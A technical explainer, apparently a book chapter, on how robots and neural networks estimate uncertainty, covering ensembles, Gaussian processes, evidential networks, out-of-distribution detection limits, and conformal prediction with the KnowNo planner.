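In a Bayesian approach, a program does not pick just one of these functions. It gives each possible set of weights *θ* a probability based on how well it explains the data *D* and how plausible it was beforehand, then averages the predictions:

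*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*) *p*(*θ* | *D*) d*θ*

The differences between these predictions represent epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the network learned. Training on photographs of tall cups without handles would rule out some of the functions and reduce the differences. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so engineers approximate it.

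A deep ensemble is a group of networks that start from different random weights and train separately on the same data. If the networks happen to learn different explanations, such as handle and height, their predictions for the tall cup differ. The planner PETS uses a similar group.

Monte Carlo dropout obtains different predictions from a single network for the same input. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's internal units at each step. Engineers normally disable it after training. If they leave it on and run the same photograph through the network several times, different units are switched off each time, so the predictions vary.

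A Laplace approximation estimates how precisely the data determine each weight. Training stops near a low point of the loss, the quantity that it minimises. The more steeply the loss rises when a weight moves away from that point, the narrower the range of values that fit the data. For a single weight, the approximation is a bell curve with a variance of 1/*h*, where *h* is the curvature of the loss at the low point. A curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. Engineers often apply this only to the network's last layer to save computation. The method covers only functions close to the trained one, so if a network recognises mugs by their handles, it gives little indication that height would have worked too.

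### Gaussian processes and distance from the data

A Gaussian process defines probabilities over functions directly, without going through a network's weights. Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot used one to predict the speeds of gaits it had not tried. The process relies on a kernel, a formula for how similar the function's values should be at two inputs. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, use this one:

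*k*(*z*, *z*′) = exp(−‖*z* − *z*′‖² / 2*ℓ*²)

Here *z* and *z*′ are the two inputs, and *ℓ* sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The kernel is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. Once the process has training inputs *Z*, its remaining variance at a new input *z* is

*u*(*z*) = *k*(*z*, *z*) − *k*(*z*, *Z*) (*K* + *λI*)⁻¹ *k*(*Z*, *z*)

*K* contains the kernel's value for every pair of training inputs, *λ* is a small allowance for noise, and *I* is the identity matrix. The first term is the uncertainty before any training, which equals 1 for this kernel. The second is how much the training examples reduce it. An example reduces it more if it is similar to *z*, and the matrix inverse keeps near-duplicates from counting as separate evidence. Far from the data, all the similarities are close to 0, so almost nothing is subtracted and the variance is close to 1.

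With one training example, the formula becomes 1 − *k*²/(1 + *λ*). If *λ* is 0.01, the variance is 0.01 at the example, 0.64 at a distance of *ℓ* and 0.98 at twice that distance.

The formula uses the training inputs but not their labels, so the variance would be the same if half the labels were wrong. The variance measures how well the training data cover an input. Keller and colleagues therefore caution that low variance in a situation does not show that the robot has learned to succeed there.

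Distances between raw images are a poor measure of similarity, since moving a mug slightly can change thousands of pixels. Keller and colleagues instead compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally to represent its input. This can fail if the network gives a gravy boat and a mug nearly the same embedding, because the variance then stays low for both.

### What each method costs a robot

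A robot often has limited computing power and needs its answers quickly. If a network takes 40 milliseconds and the robot runs it five times in a row, a gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 10 centimetres before the uncertainty estimate is ready. The four methods place their extra work at different points:

| Method | Before the robot starts work | At each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of *M* networks | Train *M* networks | Run all *M* |
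| Monte Carlo dropout with *M* runs | Train one network with dropout | Run it *M* times |
| Laplace approximation of the last layer | Compute the curvature once | Run the network once, plus a calculation for the last layer |
| Gaussian process on embeddings | Run the training examples through the network and factorise one matrix | Run the network once, plus a comparison with the stored examples |

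Keller and colleagues measured part of this difference on SmolVLA, a small VLA, in a simulation where the policy learned from new demonstrations over several rounds. A score based on disagreement between two policies needed 34.8 minutes of extra training per round and 9 minutes of scoring on a graphics processor, while a Gaussian process needed about one minute in total. After training, scoring 500 starting situations took 38.8 minutes with the two-policy score, or nearly five seconds each, and 0.8 minutes with the Gaussian process, or about a tenth of a second each.

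Some versions were slower. A Gaussian process that used embeddings from closer to the policy's output took 8.9 minutes, and another two-policy score took 13.8 minutes, so speed depends on the choice of score as well as the number of policies. Doubling the training set also makes factorising the matrix take about eight times as long. Keller and colleagues still found this practical for about 10,000 examples, and approximations exist for larger sets.

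### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

With several predictions for the same input, a program can try to separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or ambiguity in the situation, from epistemic uncertainty. The usual method is based on entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

The unit is the bit. Two equally likely labels have an entropy of 1 bit, and a label with a probability of 100% has an entropy of 0. For an ensemble, the decomposition is

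entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement

The left side is the total uncertainty. Researchers treat the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. The disagreement is the average information gained about the predicted label from learning which member made the prediction.

Suppose an ensemble has two members that can answer only "mug" or "bowl". The table shows the probability each member gives to "mug" for three objects, and the resulting uncertainties in bits.

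| Object | Members' probabilities | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoneware cup, common in training | 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Enamel camping cup, rare in training | 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gravy boat, absent from training | 99% and 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% for both cups, so a robot that used only the average could not tell the two cases apart. The decomposition shows that the members agree the stoneware cup is ambiguous but disagree about the camping cup. More photographs of camping cups would probably settle that disagreement.

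Both parts of the uncertainty are tiny for the gravy boat, although neither member of the ensemble has learned anything about gravy boats. The members may have learned the same feature, such as a handle, which a gravy boat also has. This is the same kind of mistake as labelling a dog "truck". Li and colleagues conclude that ensembles and other Bayesian methods do not fix the problem. A Gaussian process could still give the gravy boat a high variance if the gravy boat's embedding is far from those of the training objects.

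### Why ensemble members agree too often

The networks in an ensemble usually share their architecture, training data and training method, and Keller and colleagues note that they often converge to similar functions. When they do, the disagreement between the networks understates what they have failed to learn. This matters less if a robot only has to pick the situations it is most uncertain about, since the ensemble may rank situations correctly even when its uncertainty estimates are too low, but a correct ranking isn't guaranteed.

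Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that part of the problem is mathematical, because the average prediction and the number of ensemble members limit how much of the uncertainty can count as epistemic. Suppose an ensemble's average probability for "mug" is 95%, which gives a total uncertainty of 0.286 bits. With two members, the disagreement is largest if one gives 100% and the other 90%. Even then, the decomposition counts 0.234 bits as aleatoric and only 0.052 bits, or 18% of the total, as epistemic. With ten members, nine could give 100% and one 50%, which raises the largest possible epistemic share to 65%. With 20 members, 19 could give 100% and one 0%, and all of the uncertainty would be epistemic.

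The estimated uncertainty of a small ensemble of confident networks therefore cannot be mostly epistemic, whatever the networks have learned. Christensen and colleagues show that such impossible combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty occur only where the aleatoric part is at most 1/*N* bits, where *N* is the number of networks. They prove the exact boundary for two labels, but for more labels they rely on a conjecture that their simulations support.

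Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, so this limit affects them more. In experiments with networks of 4 to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest ones. The researchers had left three categories out of training to test whether the scores would detect them. The aleatoric part often did this better than the epistemic part, contrary to what the names suggest. The larger networks still detected the missing categories more accurately overall, so a small disagreement can contain useful information.

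Adding networks to the ensemble increased the epistemic share of the uncertainty and improved detection, but it also takes more computation, a serious drawback for a robot that can barely run two policies. The small number of networks is probably not the only reason the epistemic share was low. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Kirsch that a large network averages over many smaller ones internally, which would leave less for separate networks to disagree about.

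### The dispute over two kinds of uncertainty

Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether the two parts of the decomposition, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, measure different things. They calculated the rank correlation between the two scores across images, which is 1 when both scores put the images in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was at least 0.78 for all 12 methods they tested on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 on CIFAR-10. Images with high aleatoric scores therefore usually had high epistemic scores too.

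Some of this correlation is real, because ambiguous images were also less common in ImageNet's training set. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They propose using two separately designed scores instead of splitting one. When they paired the ordinary network's uncertainty with a score designed to detect unfamiliar images, the correlation was 0.15.

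*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) also found that neither of the two methods it tested fully separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Deep ensembles trained from scratch came closest. On ImageNet, their epistemic estimates behaved as intended, but their aleatoric estimates still changed with epistemic uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues had started from pretrained networks, which may have made their ensemble members more alike. Robot policies built on the same pretrained vision-language network could be more alike for the same reason.

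*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) raises the more basic objection that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. If epistemic uncertainty means uncertainty that more data would remove, its size is the entropy of the current prediction minus the entropy of the prediction after unlimited further training data. An ensemble's disagreement only estimates this difference, and the estimate can be far off. For the gravy boat, the disagreement is zero, though a few hundred labelled photographs might reverse the prediction. The paper accepts that disagreement can still help researchers choose which data to collect next.

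It suggests starting with the decision a prediction is meant to support. Uncertainty is the loss the decision-maker expects from the best available action. In this sense, a robot that puts mugs and bowls on the same shelf has no uncertainty about the stoneware cup, even though the entropy of its prediction is 1 bit. If mugs did not fit on the bowl shelf and a wrong choice could break the cup, the same probabilities would imply a large expected loss. Entropy and variance are special cases of this definition for particular ways of scoring mistakes.

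*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) keeps the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty but measures both using the variance of each label's probability, which avoids some mathematical objections to entropy. For the probability of "mug", the stoneware cup then has an aleatoric variance of 0.25 and the camping cup has an epistemic variance of 0.25. The gravy boat still has an epistemic variance of 0 because its two predictions are identical, so any measure of their disagreement is 0.

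How much this dispute matters depends on how the robot will use the result. The distinction may be unnecessary if the robot only needs to identify which labels are likely to be wrong. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods predicted errors about as well as the plain network's probabilities, with AUROC values within 0.014. The distinction becomes useful when the robot has to choose a remedy, such as moving the camera or asking for more training data.

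### Evidential networks

Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, promises to separate ignorance from ambiguity with a single run of a single network. The network outputs an amount of evidence *e*ₖ for each of *K* labels. In the basic version, a program adds 1 to each amount and computes

*S* = Σ (*e*ₖ + 1), *p*ₖ = (*e*ₖ + 1)/*S*, *u* = *K*/*S*

where *p*ₖ is the probability of a label and *u* is the uncertainty due to lack of evidence. For three labels, evidence of 100, 0 and 0 gives the first label a probability of 98% and an uncertainty *u* of 0.03. Evidence of 50, 50 and 0 also gives 0.03, but the first two labels are now equally likely, as they should be for a familiar but ambiguous cup. With no evidence at all, *u* is 1.

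In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) argue against interpreting these amounts as counts of training examples. They prove that a common way of training such networks pushes the evidence towards a fixed total of 1/*λ*, where *λ* is a setting that engineers choose. If *λ* is 0.01, the ideal evidence for an unambiguous mug is 100, whether the training set contains a thousand mugs or a million. If *λ* is 0.1, the evidence is 10, and *u* rises from 0.03 to 0.23 with no change in the data. The proof applies to an idealised network with unlimited data, but in their experiments too, networks trained on more examples became more accurate while their reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

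Evidential networks can still be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Shen, Ryu and colleagues explain that training these networks produces a large evidence total for familiar images, much like an existing method designed purely for detection. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detection needs only relative scores. An unfamiliar gravy boat has to get a higher uncertainty score than a familiar mug, but the scores need not measure how much knowledge the network lacks.

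Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) defend the approach in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. They show that its formulas correspond to a generalised form of Bayesian updating, with the evidence serving as imaginary observations. They interpret *u* as uncertainty about the label probabilities for a given input, separate from uncertainty about the network's weights, which the method leaves out. They accept that the method's epistemic uncertainty does not fall to zero even with unlimited data. Their interpretation makes the meaning of *u* clearer, but an engineer still cannot use *u* to judge how much more data a robot needs.

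As a remedy, Shen, Ryu and colleagues again use several networks, but only during training. They train each one on a different random subset of the data, then train a single evidential network to reproduce the range of their predictions. In their tests on small photographs, this method was among the best both at detecting unfamiliar images and at identifying wrong answers, and its epistemic uncertainty shrank as the training set grew. Training takes longer, but the robot only has to run one network.

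## Can a network recognise inputs unlike its training data?

If a network's scores reliably separated unfamiliar objects from familiar ones, a robot trained on mugs, bowls and plates could leave a gravy boat alone and ask what to do with it. Separating the two is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. OOD detection methods work well on some collections of images and hardly better than guessing on others, and it is difficult to predict how well they will work on a new collection.

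### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector computes a score for each image and accepts it as familiar if the score is above a threshold. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines AUROC for this task as the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three familiar mugs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar gravy boats score 0.7 and 0.4. The mug scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

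AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on how common unfamiliar objects are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. But a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 objects are unfamiliar, and a detector accepts 95% of familiar objects and rejects 90% of unfamiliar ones. It rejects 9 unfamiliar objects and about 50 familiar ones, so roughly 85% of its alarms are false. Many researchers also report the percentage of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

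### Low confidence, and why it can rise far from the data

The simplest common detector uses the highest softmax probability:

*s*(*x*) = maxₖ *p*ₖ

One method rejects an image if the network is not confident about any label. Li and colleagues tested this confidence score with 14 networks, using ImageNet as the familiar images and three other collections as the unfamiliar ones. They found it still competitive with more elaborate scores, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the ImageNet images also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average.

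Some familiar images also get low scores because several labels fit them. Many ImageNet photographs show more than one kind of object. The AUROC for telling these photographs from images of new categories was only around 0.6. Conversely, the networks were as confident about pictures of striped patterns, which belong to no ImageNet category, as about familiar images.

Confidence can even rise as an input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn a number *t* into max(0, *t*). Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If someone multiplies an image *x* by a growing number *α*, the result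 eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit for label *k* is

*f*ₖ(*αx*) = *α*(*v*ₖ · *x*) + *a*ₖ

where *v*ₖ and *a*ₖ are constants for that region. Suppose there are two labels, *v*ₖ · *x* is 2 for "mug" and 1 for "bowl", and both *a*ₖ are zero. The gap between the logits is then *α*, so the probability of "mug" is 73% when *α* is 1, 99.3% when it is 5 and 99.995% when it is 10. Temperature scaling with *T* = 2 would halve the gap, but doubling *α* would restore it. The theorem covers almost every starting input, as long as no two labels have the same *v*ₖ.

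Pixel values in a camera image are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to such images. Hein and colleagues tested the effect by scaling random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then bringing the pixel values back into the valid range. For each of the four ordinarily trained networks they tested, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still produced a confidence above 95%.

They also tried to remedy this by adding noise to the training set and penalising confident predictions on it. During training, a program altered the noise to find versions that still produced confident predictions. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for detecting pictures of house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981. For detecting images from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other categories, the AUROC was 0.856 before and 0.852 after.

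*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far enough from the training data. The guarantee may not cover a gravy boat shown to a network trained on mugs, because a gravy boat is much closer to a mug than random noise is.

### Distance between features

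Other detectors use a network's features, the numbers that it computes just before the logits. A common choice is the Mahalanobis score:

*s*(*x*) = −min꜀ (*e*(*x*) − *μ*꜀)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − *μ*꜀)

Here *e*(*x*) is the image's list of features, *μ*꜀ is the average list for training images of class *c*, and *Σ* describes how the features vary within classes. The score is low if the image is far from every class. *Σ*⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 3 in a feature with variance 1 adds 9 to the distance, while a deviation of 10 in a feature with variance 100 adds only 1.

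Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis score detected dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network might only need to respond to fur to separate cats from vehicles, and dogs have fur too.

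Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to estimate how many errors come from the features rather than the distance formula. The oracle learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features, whereas a real detector would have no unfamiliar examples to learn from. On difficult collections, even the oracle could not clearly separate familiar from unfamiliar when given new examples. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses the same features. That error is only an estimate of the limit, because a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. But a detector that has never had an unfamiliar example is unlikely to do much better than the oracle.

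The distance formula also adds errors because it includes features that do not help distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated the two, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But this selection required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the 32 combinations that best detected new ImageNet-like categories made the detector worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

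### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns *p*(*x*), the probability density of the images, without needing labels. A detector could then reject any image with a low density. For a long time this seemed more dependable than using a classifier, until *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reported a case where a model gave unfamiliar images a higher density than images like those it was trained on.

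"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" reports an experiment in which a generative model called Glow was trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested on pictures of house numbers. Likelihood was measured in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers. Two other types of generative model also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

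A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen even if the model is accurate. Suppose the training data follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Apart from a constant, the log-density at *x* is −*x*²/2, which averages −0.5 over the training data. For data from another source with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is −0.005, so the model assigns them a higher likelihood, on average, than its own training data. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues write that the house numbers "sit inside of" the CIFAR-10 distribution. Making images greyer increased their likelihood, which fits this explanation. The derivation by Nalisnick and colleagues is approximate and applies to a simplified version of Glow, so other causes may contribute in other models.

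A point can also have high density without being typical. In a bell curve with 3,072 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly every sample lies about 55 units away from it. A detector could therefore also reject images whose likelihood is unusually high. Li and colleagues object that whether an input is typical depends on which property is measured. A point at the centre is highly unusual in its distance from the centre, but the average of its coordinates is 0, which is close to the average for ordinary samples.

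### The argument that these are the wrong quantities

Li and colleagues think that better formulas will not solve the problem, because none of these scores measures whether an input came from a different distribution. Softmax confidence measures how clearly one known label fits better than the others. Feature distance measures how unusual an image is in the respects that helped to separate the known labels. A density *p*(*x* | familiar) measures how common such an input is among familiar ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that *x* is unfamiliar are proportional to

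*p*(*x* | unfamiliar) / *p*(*x* | familiar)

and the training data provide no information about the top half of this fraction.

They illustrate this with two bell curves, both with a standard deviation of 1. Familiar values centre on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2. An accurate model of the familiar values gives −2 and 2 the same density. But if both groups are equally common, a value of 2 is about seven times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, and a value of −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar. Moving the model's centre far to the left would make it describe the training data very badly but distinguish the two groups as well as possible.

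Li and colleagues then consider several common remedies, including larger networks trained on more data. These networks learn more varied features, which helps, but slowly. The largest they tested, a vision network called DINOv2 trained on images from across the internet, still had an irreducible error of more than 5% when separating ImageNet from a collection of similar but new categories. The best practical detector did worse than the oracle for every network.

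They object that ensembles and other Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's weights, which shrinks as the training set grows. With enough photographs of mugs and bowls, the measured epistemic uncertainty becomes small, even though gravy boats are as unfamiliar as before. In an experiment with a Laplace approximation of a network's last layer, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew. The objection is weaker against a Gaussian process, at least if the network gives gravy boats and mugs different features.

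Outlier exposure adds unrelated images to training and penalises confident predictions on them, much as Hein and colleagues did with noise. In a test with CIFAR-10, it improved detection of most new categories, though not of handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy on familiar categories under altered conditions by more than 10%. This makes it a poor choice for a household robot, which should still recognise a mug in dim light.

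The most direct remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class, but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines.

### When detection is mathematically possible

These experiments do not show whether a better algorithm could detect any unfamiliar input. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied when an algorithm given only familiar examples can get arbitrarily close to the best possible error rate as the number of examples grows. The algorithm has to succeed for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a given set, since nobody knows beforehand which pair the robot will face.

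If a fraction *α* of the inputs is unfamiliar, a detector *h* has the error

*R*ᵅ(*h*) = (1 − *α*) *R*ⁱⁿ(*h*) + *α* *R*ᵒᵘᵗ(*h*)

where *R*ⁱⁿ is its error on familiar inputs and *R*ᵒᵘᵗ its error on unfamiliar ones. Fang and colleagues show that learning is possible only if the lowest achievable *R*ᵅ equals the same weighted sum of the lowest *R*ⁱⁿ and the lowest *R*ᵒᵘᵗ. In other words, a single detector must be able to do nearly as well as possible on both kinds of input at once.

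This condition can fail when the distributions overlap. Suppose 20% of familiar objects and 20% of unfamiliar ones look exactly alike, and *α* is 0.5. Accepting everything reduces *R*ⁱⁿ to zero, and rejecting everything reduces *R*ᵒᵘᵗ to zero, so the weighted sum of these minimums is zero. But any single detector must either accept or reject the identical objects, so its total error is at least 10%. The right choice depends on *α*, and the familiar examples contain no information about *α*.

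Fang and colleagues prove that, for a broad range of detectors, detection is impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. For standard fully connected networks, it is possible in this case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the result gives little assurance for a training set of realistic size. The 2024 paper extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so they still apply when a detector is judged only on how it ranks inputs.

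Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic, though they also prove that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough, even with no restriction on the detector. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps where unfamiliar inputs might lie. They look for assumptions that would rule this out. Some let us calculate in advance how many examples will be enough, while others guarantee only that the algorithm will eventually stop with a good detector.

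| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Can an algorithm learn to detect unfamiliar inputs? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| A known minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes |
| Familiar or unfamiliar inputs have a density that changes smoothly | Yes |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The region is convex and familiar inputs have a density | Yes, but nobody can fix the number of examples in advance |

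For the minimum gap and the smooth densities, an engineer can also set the number of examples in advance if the spread of the familiar inputs has a known limit.

Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm accepts an input only if no possible pair of distributions consistent with the training examples would make it unfamiliar. If the minimum gap is *τ*, the algorithm accepts everything within a distance *τ* of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar inputs as the examples fill the familiar region. But filling the region may take an impractical number of examples. If ten examples cover a line, covering a 20-dimensional cube with the same spacing takes 10²⁰.

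### Pretrained features and narrower detectors

The impossibility theorems apply to algorithms that must cope with every possible arrangement of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and a robot in a kitchen may face an easier problem. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do well on benchmarks because the images have favourable properties, such as a gap between the familiar and unfamiliar ones. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that detection can be learned when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style.

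Whether there is a gap depends on how one measures distance. Dogs and cats overlapped in the features of a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, but a network trained on many animals could separate them. This is the best argument for using pretrained features. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that those with higher accuracy on ImageNet were generally better at detecting new categories. They recommend extensive pretraining on many classes for classifiers used as detectors, though they do not think this solves the problem.

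Part of the improvement came from networks whose pretraining had included the supposedly new categories. Detection improved sharply for these networks, although their accuracy on the familiar categories hardly changed. Their results are not a valid test of whether a network can recognise something it has never encountered, but such pretraining may be good enough for a robot. If it included gravy boats, the features can separate them from mugs even if the robot has no label or grasp for them. The advantage disappears if the object was also rare or absent in the pretraining data.

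Engineers can also build detectors for particular changes instead of trying to detect everything. Fang and colleagues recommend different algorithms for different situations because they do not expect any one algorithm to work in all of them. Li and colleagues' experiments offer limited support for this approach. Their extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resembled its training examples, and choosing the right features for a known collection improved the Mahalanobis score considerably. A home robot could have one detector for a fogged lens and another for a cat on the counter, each trained on examples, but neither would help with a problem the engineers had not thought of.

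### An unfamiliar tablecloth and a glued-down mug

A new tablecloth changes much of the camera image, so a detector may well raise an alarm even though the robot could put the mug away as usual. The alarm may also be justified. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot can learn to identify objects by their backgrounds, because cooking utensils usually appear in kitchens, and then fail to recognise a pan on a sofa. A score for how unusual the image is does not distinguish a harmless tablecloth from one that would cause the network to make a mistake.

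Engineers also try to make networks insensitive to changes like this, so that a mug gets the same label on any tablecloth. Li and colleagues observe that this conflicts with using the network's predictions to detect the change. The more the engineers succeed, the less one can tell about the tablecloth from the predictions. This hardly matters if the robot only has to put the mug away.

Frequent false alarms would matter, because few households would keep a robot that stopped every time the light changed. A robot that checks one image per second with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would average three false alarms a minute. They would probably come in bursts, because successive images are similar. Sinha and colleagues note that it is often unclear how a method tested on collections of new objects will affect a robot at work.

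Suppose instead that someone has glued a familiar white mug to the counter. Its image is the same as a loose mug's, so any score computed from the image alone is the same too. Over many such pairs of mugs, the AUROC for telling glued from loose is 0.5, however large the network or its training set. The robot would need other evidence, such as the force on its gripper when it tries to lift the mug.

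## Can a robot be given a guaranteed error rate?

Engineers can guarantee a limit on a robot's average error rate, even if its network's probabilities are badly calibrated. The usual method is conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen average rate. If a set contains one answer, the robot acts on it, and if the set contains several, the robot can ask a person to choose. But the guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the held-out examples, which is hard to ensure when a robot starts working in someone's home.

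### Nineteen held-out cases and two bowls

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model gives each possible action a probability. To decide which probabilities are high enough, engineers first collect *n* situations in which they know the right action. They then follow three steps:

1. They compute a score for the right action in each situation, usually 1 minus the probability that the model gave it. A high score means that the model considered the right action unlikely.
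2. They choose an acceptable error rate *α*, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one ranked ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
3. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 19 situations and an *α* of 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.7, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.3. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35. Both stay in the set, so the robot asks which one to use. If the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl stays, and the robot puts it in the microwave.

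The guarantee comes from counting. Add the right action's score in the new situation to the 19 old scores. If nothing sets the new situation apart, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It takes one of the lowest 18 with a probability of 18/20, or 90%, and the right action is then in the set. In general,

*P*(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − *α*

This argument assumes that the scores are exchangeable, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same when the scores are reordered. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) notes that exchangeability is a weaker requirement. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable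 but not independent.

The argument does not require accurate probabilities. A poor model gives many right actions high scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger, so the robot asks more often. The method needs at least nine examples for an error rate of 10%, and at least 99 for 1%. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the robot has to keep every answer.

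The 90% also applies to all the sets together, including those that lead the robot to ask a question. Suppose that in 100 situations the robot gets 50 sets with one action and 50 with several. If all the sets with several actions contain the right one, but 10 of the single actions are wrong, coverage is 90%, but the robot is right only 80% of the time when it acts without asking.

### KnowNo: a planner that asks

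Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, appear to have been the first to use conformal prediction with a language-model planner. Their system, KnowNo, turns planning into a multiple-choice test. Given the instruction and a description of the scene, a language model writes four possible next steps. A program adds "an option not listed here" and labels the options A to E. The model then gives a probability for each letter.

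Scoring letters avoids a problem with scoring whole sentences, whose probabilities depend heavily on their length. The options varied most in length in simulated tasks with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks". In those tasks, the robot asked for help every time with sentence scores and 79% of the time with letter scores.

A task with several steps needs a different calibration, because each action changes what the robot faces next. Even if the errors were independent, five steps with 90% coverage each would all be covered only 59% of the time. Ren and colleagues treat a whole task as one calibration example, scored as one minus the lowest probability the model assigned to a correct action at any step. If the correct actions had probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the task's score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The robot applies the resulting threshold at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole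 sequence.

The researchers tested KnowNo on three real robots. One arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences. A mobile robot in an office kitchen received requests such as "place the bowl in the microwave", or had to work out whether "it is rotten" referred to the apple or the bottled water. A third robot, with two arms, received only ambiguous requests. It asked for help in nine of its ten trials and succeeded in nine. The table compares KnowNo on the first two robots with Simple Set, a method that adds options, most probable first, until their total probability passes a target. The researchers adjusted that target so that both methods planned correctly at the same rate.

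| Task and method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, never asking | | 41% | 38% | none |
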